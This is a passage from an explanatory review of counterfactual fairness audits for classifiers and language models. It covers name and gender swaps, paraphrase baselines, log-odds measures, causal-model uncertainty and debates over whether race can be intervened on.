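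The smallest flip rates are hard to interpret. A flip rate of 2.53% is about 6 of the 230 pairs. Five new annotators checked the images and found that the edits had preserved three other features (blond hair, gray hair and smiling) in only 96% of cases on average. If an edit accidentally changes someone's hair color, a hair-color classifier should change its output.

More recent audits check more closely for side effects. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited each of 48 photos of people at work to show ten combinations of race and gender, with instructions to change only the face. The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the backgrounds stayed nearly the same. Facial expressions drifted in 12.1% of the edited images. Leaving those images out barely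 changed the pattern of preferences in a test that asked which person would be more comfortable to approach for directions.

A subtler side effect was that the new face could clash with the old body or clothes. In a test where models guessed salaries from photos, they guessed 12.9% higher for men than for women overall. The gap was 11.2% when the edited face matched the gender in the original photo and 14.8% when it did not. The mismatch seems to have widened the gap somewhat, but most of the gap remained without it.

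Chen and colleagues also asked models to compare two versions of the same photo, telling them to approximate how people in society might judge by appearance, even if the judgments reflected stereotypes. The models tended to pick men as having higher incomes and women as safer to approach. These answers show that the models can reproduce the stereotypes, but they are weaker evidence that the models would apply them when making a decision.

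### Swapping names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers by sending out fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In one such experiment with 108 large US companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the design with 14 language models acting as hiring managers. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

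GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align later models with human values reversed the bias. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in the comparison, so the results don't show whether other models from that year had the same bias.

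The net gap understates how often the name mattered. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two applications in 1,396 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. The answer was yes only for the White name in 953 pairs and only for the Black name in 443. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a net gap of 3.01 points in favor of Black names but changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2%. Some of these flips may have nothing to do with race, since any two names also differ in other ways.

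A name swap is an attribute flip, so it would not detect a model that disadvantaged Black applicants by rewarding prestigious internships that they had less access to.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less evidence of bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the names on job applications, loan applications and emergency-room cases, and asked the models to rate the cases, make decisions about them or rank them. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. In ranking tasks, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race or ethnicity.

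They also found a weakness in simple name swaps. When they showed a model four copies of one application under names from different racial groups, it always ranked them equally. It did the same when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked afterward about the purpose of the request, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. A tie between identical applications therefore doesn't show how a model would treat real applicants, who are never identical. To avoid this problem, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the name comparison among applications of varying quality and balanced the names across them, so that group differences appeared only in the averages. This method was precise enough for hiring rankings, but not for loans or emergency cases, to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

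Bias can also enter before anyone makes a decision. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four language models write nearly a million résumé summaries with the names varied. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language shifted subtly with the name, mainly in the most extreme cases. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, the shifts made its decisions less stable in both directions but did not consistently favor one group, so an audit that reports only the average gap could miss the effect.

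## Did the prediction change because of the attribute or because of the edit?

A classifier that reacts to any rewording will also react to a swapped pronoun. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should compare every swap with a harmless edit of the same size.

They illustrate the problem with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender is clinically irrelevant. In one version of each question, they swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" for "she". In another, a language model reworded one randomly chosen sentence, changing about as many tokens as the swap had. They then tested two open models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

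| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

In the smaller model, swapping the patient's gender changed one diagnosis in seven, but rewording a sentence changed almost as many. An auditor who ran only the swap might have attributed all of those changes to gender. In the larger model, the swap changed more diagnoses than the paraphrase did, but only by 1.4 percentage points.

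### Why a swap is more than one change

A text can convey a patient's gender through a noun, a pronoun, a name or a combination of these. Each choice also changes other things, such as how common the words are and how the sentence divides into tokens.

Causal inference usually relies on the assumption, described in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, that an exposure has the same effect on a person however they came to be exposed. If the assumption fails, a person can have several potential outcomes under what looks like one treatment, so the treatment no longer has a single effect. Yang and colleagues argue that the assumption fails for language models, so every edit is a compound treatment that combines the attribute with its wording.

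The literature on compound treatments offers three ways forward. Researchers can define the treatment so narrowly that only one version remains, show that the effect is stable across versions, or settle for an average effect over versions. Yang and colleagues take a form of the last approach, which works as follows:

1. Make the swap and measure the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original text, keeping the meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
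3. Run the classifier on the original, the swapped text and the paraphrase.
4. Measure how far each edit moved the output, and test whether the swap moved it further.

Matching the size of the edits matters because paraphrases that change more of the text also change more answers. When a model decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. For a patient who described herself as "28F", the gender swap changed only one token, so the matching paraphrase just replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

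### A medical audit with and without the baseline

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, found that patients' gender and the writing style of their descriptions influenced language models more than they influenced medical students. They gave patient descriptions to four models and 36 students, and asked whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a lab test. They then swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "maybe", or made the language "colorful" with exclamations and intensifiers. They measured stability by the mutual information between the answers before and after an edit, and it was higher for the students.

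Mutual information is a questionable measure of stability. A model that answers "yes" to every case has zero mutual information between its answers before and after the edit, even though no edit changes its answer. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a resource, so some of their apparent instability may only reflect how little their answers varied.

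Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests on 100 of the descriptions with two Llama 3.1 models. They compared each edit with a matched paraphrase using five measures: the flip rate, two other measures based on yes-or-no answers, and two based on the models' probabilities. They ran 120 tests in total, covering four edits, three questions and two models. After correction for multiple testing, only five were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. None of the gender tests was significant, and the differences were small and varied in sign. The gender edits did not have a significantly larger effect than adding an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment.

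Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt because their output is partly random. To measure this, the researchers ran each prompt ten times. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than chance alone would. These 14 included two gender swaps on the larger model. Only two of the 14, both for colorful language, also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may account for part of the drop. Still, controlling only for randomness would have left some apparent evidence of gender sensitivity.

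A strict baseline could also hide real effects. To check for this, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect a very large effect, but smaller ones are harder to detect with 100 descriptions. For the question about visiting a clinician, colorful language raised the smaller model's flip rate by 6 percentage points more than the paraphrase did, but the test on flip rates was not significant.

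Another limitation is that a paraphrase can change the meaning of a medical text. Even a small change of wording can alter the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The model may then be right to change its answer, but this inflates the baseline against which the effect of the swap is compared. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as showing only that they could not distinguish the swap from the paraphrase, not that the model ignores gender.

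### Shifts that a flip rate misses

The flip rate counts only changes that cross the decision boundary. Suppose a version of classifier P adds half a point whenever the file lists the applicant as a member of group 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the score of the applicant with X = 5 to 5.5, which is still below the threshold of 6. If all test scores are whole numbers, no attribute flip changes a decision, so the flip rate is zero even though the classifier gives everyone in group 1 an extra half point.

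If an edit lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same but the model has become less confident. Yang and colleagues recommend measures that compare these probabilities directly, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In simulations where they set the size of the effect, this measure reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed. However, it requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial developers do not provide.

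The divergence measures how far an output moved but not in which direction. To measure direction, the researchers used log-odds, ln(p / (1 - p)), where p is a probability. Log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower.

They applied this to *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and had two Qwen3 models identify the profession. They then swapped the gendered words and recorded the change in the log-odds of "professor" relative to a matched paraphrase. A regression coded each swap as +1 if it made the person female and -1 if male. The two directions were equally common, so any shift that editing caused regardless of direction would cancel out, leaving only the part that depended on gender.

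Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger one. The regression gave very strong evidence that the effect was real. Yet the gender swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's difference in flip rates was no longer significant, although the regression estimated about the same shift in log-odds.

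The shift changed few answers because the models usually gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. If a biography's log-odds start at 0, a drop of 0.5 lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. If they start at 15, the same drop lowers it from 99.99997% to 99.99995%. Even if the log-odds followed a bell curve centered on the decision boundary, only about 1% of biographies would be close enough for the shift to change the answer.

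The bias is therefore real but has little effect on this task. The same shift could matter much more for a model whose scores are often near the decision threshold, or for an employer ranking candidates with nearly equal scores.

Yang and colleagues used the same method and found little evidence of racial bias in decisions about pain medication. They repeated an earlier study that had used the Q-Pain dataset to show that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, treated some racial and gender groups differently. They found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, and in four of the five, a paraphrase also had a significant effect. That alone doesn't rule out racial bias, because both effects could be real. In a more direct comparison using regression, changing a patient from white to Asian made GPT-2 significantly less likely to recommend treatment when the baseline was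 an added sentence, but not when it was a paraphrase of matching size (p = 0.43). Two newer models showed no significant bias against Black or Asian patients with either baseline.

### When the changes point the same way

Most of the framework's tests compare only the size of changes, not their direction, which can hide a systematic advantage. Suppose that listing applicants as members of group 1 raises everyone's score by one point, while rewording their applications raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one. Both edits change every score by one point, so a test of size finds no difference between them, even though the first raises the average score by a point and the second leaves it unchanged.

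This distinction affects how to interpret the re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decision questions from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023). The questions cover 70 situations, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, and "yes" always favors the person described. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender, and compared the log-odds of "yes" with those for a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavored people over 60.

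Yang and colleagues ran the same questions on the two Llama models and found a similar pattern in the raw differences. For the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, which would raise a 50% probability to 73%. Describing them as 100 years old lowered the log-odds by 0.72. But none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures.

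All of those measures ignore whether a change helps or hurts the person, so the result is compatible with a consistent preference for Black applicants, as long as paraphrases cause equally large changes in mixed directions. The averages suggest that something like this may be happening, since all six changes of race or gender raised the log-odds for both models. But the six comparisons share a white male reference, so a quirk in how the models respond to that description could have affected them all. It would be more informative to test whether the average shift in favor of each group exceeds the average shift from paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues note that their results for Llama do not contradict the original findings for Claude.

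Tamkin and colleagues had dealt with wording differently, by rewriting the questions in several styles. Emotional language made the differences larger and a formal bulleted list made them smaller, but the direction stayed the same. When they replaced explicit descriptions of race and gender with names, the preferences became much smaller and, for Black applicants, were no longer statistically significant. The evidence for a consistent direction is therefore strong across question styles but weaker across ways of indicating race.

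The direction of the changes also helps rule out mere instability in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. When GPT-3.5 gave different answers to paired applications, it favored the White name more than twice as often as the Black name. If the model had only been unstable, it should have favored each about equally often. But the imbalance could still come from something other than race, such as one set of names being more common in the training data, and paraphrasing the rest of the application wouldn't rule that out.

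### Does the cause matter to the person harmed?

Bad advice harms a patient just as much when it comes from a model's general instability as when it comes from sexism. The definition of fairness in Garg and colleagues also makes no exception for instability, so the smaller MedQA model fails it on 14.9% of questions, even though the paraphrase result suggests that the failure is part of a wider lack of robustness.

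Knowing the cause still helps in choosing a remedy. If a model also changes its diagnosis when "somewhat" becomes "fairly", training it to ignore gendered words would do little to make it stable. But a generally unstable model can still treat groups unequally, because the errors caused by instability may fall mostly on one group.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited 208 patient messages in nine ways and gave them to four language models. Compared with repeated runs of the original message, swapping the patient's gender changed an additional 7.8% of the recommendations about managing at home. Typos changed an additional 7.0%, and extra spaces 6.4%. These figures are consistent with gender swaps being only slightly more disruptive than other small edits.

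After the researchers inserted extra spaces into patients' messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Extra spaces have nothing to do with gender, so comparing a gender swap with a paraphrase would not reveal this disparity. To find it, an auditor has to make the same edit to everyone's messages and compare the resulting errors by group.

The type of error matters too. For several edits, the advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but women were more often wrongly told to stay at home. The flip rate alone would have suggested that men were worse off. Abinitha Gourabathina, the lead author, told MIT News in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one.

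These findings are less certain than the simple comparison of edits because clinicians' judgments were available for only some of the messages, and a language model both made some of the edits and classified the answers. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the disparities as signs of general brittleness and don't claim that a particular edit will always shift care in the same direction.

### Would the result hold for nearby sentences?

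An audit can also give the wrong answer because it uses too few sentences. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) therefore creates additional test sentences by using a language model to replace up to three words in each original with others that fit the context. The new sentences should sound natural, but they don't have to keep the original meaning. The method then swaps a word such as "actor" for "actress" in each one and averages the signed change in the classifier's output.

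They applied this method to a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. To see whether the method could uncover hidden bias, they chose 34 test sentences in which swapping a gendered word changed the predicted probability by less than 0.005. They then generated about 2.3 million variations of these sentences, and the classifier gave noticeably more positive predictions for most of the female words than for their male counterparts. It had shown the same tendency on the full test set, so the hidden bias was probably not an artifact of the new sentences.

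For "actor" and "actress", the bias reversed. The classifier slightly favored "actor" on average across the audit's only two original sentences for this pair, but favored "actress" across the 141,780 variations. One of the originals was a harsh review that the classifier rated about 95% negative with either word. Changing three other words made the review milder, and replacing "actor" with "actress" then raised the classifier's probability that it was positive from 52% to 64%. As with the biographies, the classifier's confidence had hidden the effect of gender. Because the researchers had selected sentences with almost no visible bias, the experiment shows that a small audit can be misleading, but not how often.

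Replacing a word with a synonym can also change a prediction after small changes elsewhere in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested networks that other researchers had trained to withstand synonym substitutions. For two of these networks, they could find a variation of about 96% of the test sentences in which a synonym changed the prediction. On average, they had to alter only 1.3 other words. Some of the changed predictions may have been justified, since people judged that the synonym preserved the sentiment in only 71% of the altered sentences they rated, compared with 85% of the originals.

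Testing more sentences makes an average more stable, but it does not separate the effect of the attribute from the effect of the word that expresses it. The film-review classifier's predictions became more negative when Zhang and colleagues replaced "gay" with "straight". This looked like a bias against straight people until they checked the training data. Critics often dismissed bad films as "straight to video", and 71 of the 89 training reviews containing "straight" were negative.

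## What if the causal model behind the test is wrong?

An auditor who compares people with their causal twins relies on a causal model. If the model is wrong, the audit can flag a fair classifier or pass an unfair one. More data will correct some mistakes, such as a badly estimated coefficient. But two models can match all the data anyone could collect and still imply different twins for the same person.

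### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose again that U is 3, 4, 5 or 6, with a quarter of each group at each value. The auditor believes that X = U + 2A. The rival model is the reversed one from the comparison with demographic parity, where X = U in group 0 and X = 11 - U in group 1.

| Score in group 0 | Twin's score if X = U + 2A | Twin's score if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
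| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |

Under both models, a quarter of group 1 gets each of the scores 5, 6, 7 and 8. Even randomly assigning people to groups at birth wouldn't distinguish the models, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

The applicant with a score of 5 has a twin with a score of 7 under one model and 6 under the other. P rejects the applicant and accepts either twin, so its decision for this person flips under both models. But across the whole population, P's flip rate is 50% under the auditor's model and 100% under the rival. Q's flip rate is 0% under the auditor's model and 50% under the rival, so Q is fair only if the auditor's model is right.

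Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and experiments. In the admissions case, we can produce them by adding a hidden trait that decides which of the two models applies to each person. Q's flip rate can then be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how common the trait is, while the scores in each group stay the same. Kusner and colleagues therefore regard whatever remains of a model after testing as conjecture, which researchers should revise if new measurements contradict it.

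Knowing the causal graph doesn't solve the problem, since both models have the same arrows, from A and U to X. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that observational data and the full causal graph are not enough to compute the measures behind counterfactual fairness, even if no hidden factor affects more than one variable.

One response is to report a range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for recidivism scores, using a graph in which race affects the score directly and through prior criminal records. In the admissions example, the range for P is 50% to 100%, and the range for Q is 0% to 50%. If the groups have the same background factors, the auditor can conclude that P is unfair, but can't tell whether Q is.

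The other response is to restrict the form of the equations. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a result by Pearl that if the equations are linear, experiments that determine the coefficients also determine every counterfactual. Linearity rules out the reversed model, in which joining group 1 adds five points for someone with U = 3 but subtracts one for someone with U = 6. The restriction seems reasonable for a school test, but we can't confirm it from the scores.

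### How much does hidden confounding matter?

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences two or more variables in the model. In the law-school data, for example, family income might affect both GPA and LSAT scores. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could become if its designers had overlooked such a factor. For the law-school data, the method works as follows:

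1. Fit Model A, in which race affects GPA, and both race and GPA affect the LSAT. Assume that the error terms of the two scores are independent.
2. Subtract Model A's predictions from the actual scores, and train a predictor of first-year grades on the residuals. If Model A is true, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Choose a correlation p between the two error terms to represent hidden confounding. Fit Model B, which has the same arrows as Model A but includes this correlation, to the same data.
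4. Treat Model B as the truth and use it to compute each student's twin.
5. Compute the twin's residuals with Model A's equations, as the designers would, and run the predictor on them.
6. Average the squared difference between each student's prediction and their twin's. Repeat from step 3 with other values of p.

The researchers vary p because it generally cannot be estimated from the data. An auditor can also work backward by deciding how much unfairness would be unacceptable, finding the smallest p that produces it, and asking experts whether that much confounding is plausible. Statisticians have used this kind of reasoning since Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

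A limit on p resembles the perturbation radius in a test of local robustness, but it restricts how much the auditor's assumptions can change rather than how much a person's data can change.

On the law-school data, the unfairness jumped as p moved away from 0, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a small error in the form of the model and the final climb from numerical instability. If so, the most informative part of the curve is the middle, where the amount of confounding made little difference.

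The flatness is less reassuring than it looks, because linear equations fitted without a penalty on large weights would give exactly zero unfairness at every p. Changing p shifts race's effect on the LSAT between the direct path and the path through GPA, but the total effect stays the same, and the twin's scores depend only on the total. Any unfairness in this test must therefore come from nonlinear equations or from the penalty.

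With more than two variables, the worst case is harder to find because some combinations of correlations are impossible. If one variable's error correlates at p with the errors of two others, and those two are uncorrelated with each other, p can't exceed about 0.71. The researchers therefore used an optimizer to search for the most damaging combination within a limit. They applied this to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization, with race as the protected attribute. The curve again rose, leveled off and rose slightly at the end.

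In both datasets, the supposedly fair predictor scored lower than two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding. But the researchers scored the fair predictor by comparing its outputs for students or staff with its outputs for their twins, while they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's output on the original data. So the result doesn't show that the ordinary predictors treat twins less equally.

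The same kind of analysis can support a finding of discrimination. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports an audit for a forbidden direct effect of sex, with a compliance threshold of 0.05. As the assumed confounding strength rises from 0 to 1.5, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stays above the threshold and is about 0.21 at the maximum strength. The finding of non-compliance therefore holds across the range tested, but someone still has to judge whether the real confounding could be stronger than 1.5.

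### Records of selected people

The tests by Kilbertus and colleagues allow for hidden links among the scores, but not between race and the scores' error terms. Race can become linked to the error terms when the records include only some people. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police records in which drug possession is more common among people of one race. Race may affect drug possession, for example through economic circumstances. Or race may have no effect on it, but the police stop people based on both race and something unrecorded that is related to drugs, such as suspicious behavior. If officers stop members of one group almost at random and members of another only when they behave suspiciously, drugs will be more common among those stopped from the second group.

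The records fit both explanations. A person's twin may differ in drug possession under the first explanation but never under the second. Adjusting the statistics until the association disappears doesn't show which explanation is right.

Fawkes and colleagues argue that selection can even make it unclear what a twin represents. In the law-school data, the twin might be the applicant as they would have been if born with a different sex, assuming they would still have applied. Or it might be the applicant with a different sex at the moment of application, in which case it makes no sense to recompute GPA and LSAT scores, because the applicant earned them earlier. Fawkes and colleagues reject both readings and conclude that when selection has made the groups' background factors differ, it is hard to give the computed twins any correct causal interpretation.

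### When the graph is uncertain

The number of possible causal graphs grows rapidly with the number of variables, reaching 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Valério and colleagues therefore audit a classifier against many graphs. They run a graph-search algorithm on 100 resampled copies of the data, collect every graph that fits equally well, and build twins from each. The spread of switch rates across the graphs indicates how much the verdict depends on the choice of graph.

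They demonstrated this on simulated data with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers used only the features. The table shows how often a negative prediction from a logistic regression would have been positive if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| What the auditor tells the algorithm | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
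| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

The classifier and data are the same in every row. The first interval is wide because the direction of an arrow often can't be determined from the data alone. If the algorithm draws an arrow from X₁ to A instead of from A to X₁, changing A no longer changes X₁. An auditor who relied on a single graph could have reported almost any rate up to 60%.

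The second and third rows give opposite verdicts, both with narrow intervals. A narrow interval shows that the graphs still under consideration give similar results, but this may be only because the auditor ruled out the correct graph.

Something similar happened with the Adult census data. Without restrictions on the causal order, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers specified that age, native country, race and sex come before the other variables, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. These restrictions are easy to defend, since a person's occupation does not cause their sex. In the COMPAS audit, a similar ordering raised the average switch rates and narrowed the intervals.

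The search results nevertheless became less certain for the protected attribute and its descendants, the part of the graph that matters most for the audit. Valério and colleagues score uncertainty from 0, when every arrow is consistently present or absent, to 1, when every arrow is as likely to be present as absent. In COMPAS, the restrictions lowered this score from 0.59 to 0.26 for the whole graph but raised it from 0.26 to 0.33 for race and its descendants. In Adult, they raised it from 0.50 to 0.67 for the whole graph and from 0.65 to 0.76 for sex and its descendants. The unrestricted search on Adult had consistently produced some arrows that made no sense, and the plausible ones that replaced them appeared less consistently. The verdict can still be stable if the remaining graphs differ only in arrows that have little effect on the classifier.

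Valério and colleagues assume no hidden variables, while Kilbertus and colleagues vary the hidden correlations but keep the graph fixed. Neither approach would detect the reversed admissions model, because it has the same graph as the auditor's model, has no hidden confounding, and differs only in the form of one equation.

### What a partly known graph can guarantee

A developer can build a counterfactually fair predictor without knowing the causal model's equations by using only variables that don't descend from the protected attribute, A. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find these variables when the directions of some arrows are unknown. Its algorithm sorts variables by whether they descend from A in every graph consistent with what is known (definite descendants), in only some (possible descendants), or in none (definite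 non-descendants). A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever of these graphs is correct.

If nothing in the graph causes A, we can tell which variables are its descendants, so the developer can choose the same inputs as if the whole graph were known. For example, suppose A, X and Z are all related to one another, but A and Z become independent once we know X. Three graphs fit this pattern: A → X → Z, A ← X ← Z, and A ← X → Z. If nothing causes A, only the first remains, so X and Z are both descendants of A. The assumption is plausible for sex, because education and salary do not cause it.

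In simulations with ten variables, Zuo and colleagues compared a predictor that used only definite non-descendants with one that used all the non-descendants in the true graph. Their average errors were 1.137 and 1.065, so not knowing the graph raised the error by about 7%. The fairness restriction raised it much more, since a predictor that used every variable had an error of only 0.621. Adding possible descendants to the first predictor reduced its error to 1.031, but its predictions for twins then differed by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.288 for the predictor that used every variable.

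Making predictions fair reduced accuracy much less in a dataset of 395 mathematics students. In the learned graph, sex had only four descendants: study time, going out with friends, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving out sex and these four variables raised the error in predicted grades only from 3.49 to 3.51. The predictor that used every variable gave students and their counterfactual twins grades that differed by 0.76 on average.

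This guarantee also assumes no hidden confounders or selection bias, and it helps developers more than auditors. If a classifier uses a descendant of A, the graph alone isn't enough to determine whether the classifier is fair. In the admissions example, the only feature, the test score, is a descendant. A developer who avoided all descendants would have no features left, and an auditor would still need the equation to decide whether Q's subtraction is correct.

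### Comparing people with their neighbors

An auditor who doesn't trust any causal model can compare each person with similar people in the data. Loftus and colleagues note that this resembles counterfactual fairness if the comparison uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, because a close match can then approximate the person's counterfactual twin. But the result depends on who counts as similar, and noise in the data can change who does.

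Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, works out when such audits are stable. The audit finds each person's k nearest neighbors and averages how closely their predictions agree with the person's own. Suppose every record moves by at most ε, perhaps because of measurement error, while the predictions stay fixed. Two people can each move by ε, so the distance between them can change by at most 2ε. The farthest of the k neighbors may become 2ε more distant and the nearest non-neighbor 2ε closer, so the gap between those two distances shrinks by at most 4ε. If the gap was originally larger than 4ε, the person keeps the same neighbors and the same audit score.

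Suppose an auditor compares an applicant with the person whose test score is closest, 0.3 points away, and the next closest person is 0.7 points away. The two distances differ by 0.4 points, so the applicant keeps the same neighbor as long as every score moves by less than 0.1 points. When agreement is measured from 0 to 1, a change of neighbors changes the audit score by at most the number of people who entered or left the neighborhood divided by k, the number of neighbors compared.

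In tests on the Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets, neighborhoods changed most in COMPAS, where the gaps were smaller. With ε = 0.05, random noise reduced the gap by at most 0.047 in any dataset, well below the proven limit of 0.2. This suggests that ordinary noise is much milder than the worst case.

This property differs from local robustness, which concerns changes in the prediction. Here the predictions stay fixed, and only the people the auditor compares change. Even a perfectly stable audit can compare the wrong people. For example, if the auditor matches applicants on test scores, Q will look unfair however large the gaps are.

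### Can race be switched?

All of these methods assume that a correct causal model exists, even if nobody knows it. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt this when the protected attribute is race or sex. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu are the best-known critics. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who disagree with them, summarize the objection as follows:

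1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, which means that one can intervene on race alone and trace the results back to it.
3. Race is socially constructed. It consists partly of social norms about such things as names, neighborhoods, education and work, so it is impossible to change race without changing these too.
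4. Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

An auditor might take a Black applicant named Jamal, who attended Howard University, a historically Black university, and change his race to white while keeping his name and education. But the name and the university would then mean something different to an employer, so the auditor hasn't really kept them fixed. In the admissions example, the arrow from A to X represents schooling as separate from group membership and caused by it. If attending worse schools is part of what it means to belong to group 0, the two points are not simply an effect of membership.

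Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest replacing causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show what makes up a category. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), they argue that such a diagram contains everything needed to debate which practices are discriminatory.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which of three theories of race would allow an auditor to switch a person's race. If race doesn't exist, as skeptics believe, there is nothing to switch. If it is a social position marked by ancestry, appearance and relations of power, as constructivists believe, it can't be separated from those relations. The only option left is to treat race as a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated and likely to reinforce harmful associations.

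Part of their criticism applies better to attribute flips than to counterfactual fairness. They describe the definition as changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same, but causal twins can differ in every descendant of race. Their harder question is how anyone knows which facts about a person do not depend on race. In the admissions example, the auditor has to assume that U does not. If the talents a society recognizes and develops also depend on group membership, there may be no such U.

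Kasirzadeh and Smart would still allow counterfactuals, but they propose that developers who use them state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether their choice could cause harm.

### Replies, and narrower tests

Kusner and colleagues call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could do them all together. In the admissions example, these might include moving a child to a different school or changing the name on an application. Experiments that randomize names would intervene on one aspect of race, which Kusner and colleagues call "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on how race is perceived either, so researchers still have to specify what they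 are changing.

Loftus and colleagues avoid the question of whether someone of a different race would still be the same person. They say the definition can be read as comparing two hypothetical individuals with the same background factors but different values of the protected attribute A. Someone still has to decide what counts as a background factor.

Mossé and colleagues reject the assumption that race and its components must appear side by side in one model. They compare race with color. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, and also because it is crimson. Changing the object from red to blue requires changing its exact shade, yet its redness still causes the pecking. Likewise, race can be a high-level description of many lower-level facts about a person. Changing race then means changing some of those facts, and the modeler has to state which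 ones. This makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, since modelers who choose different facts can reach different verdicts about the same institution.

If the original objection succeeded, it would also threaten US employment law, which, as Mossé and colleagues point out, relies on causal reasoning too. In 2020, the Supreme Court described its test for sex discrimination as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes.

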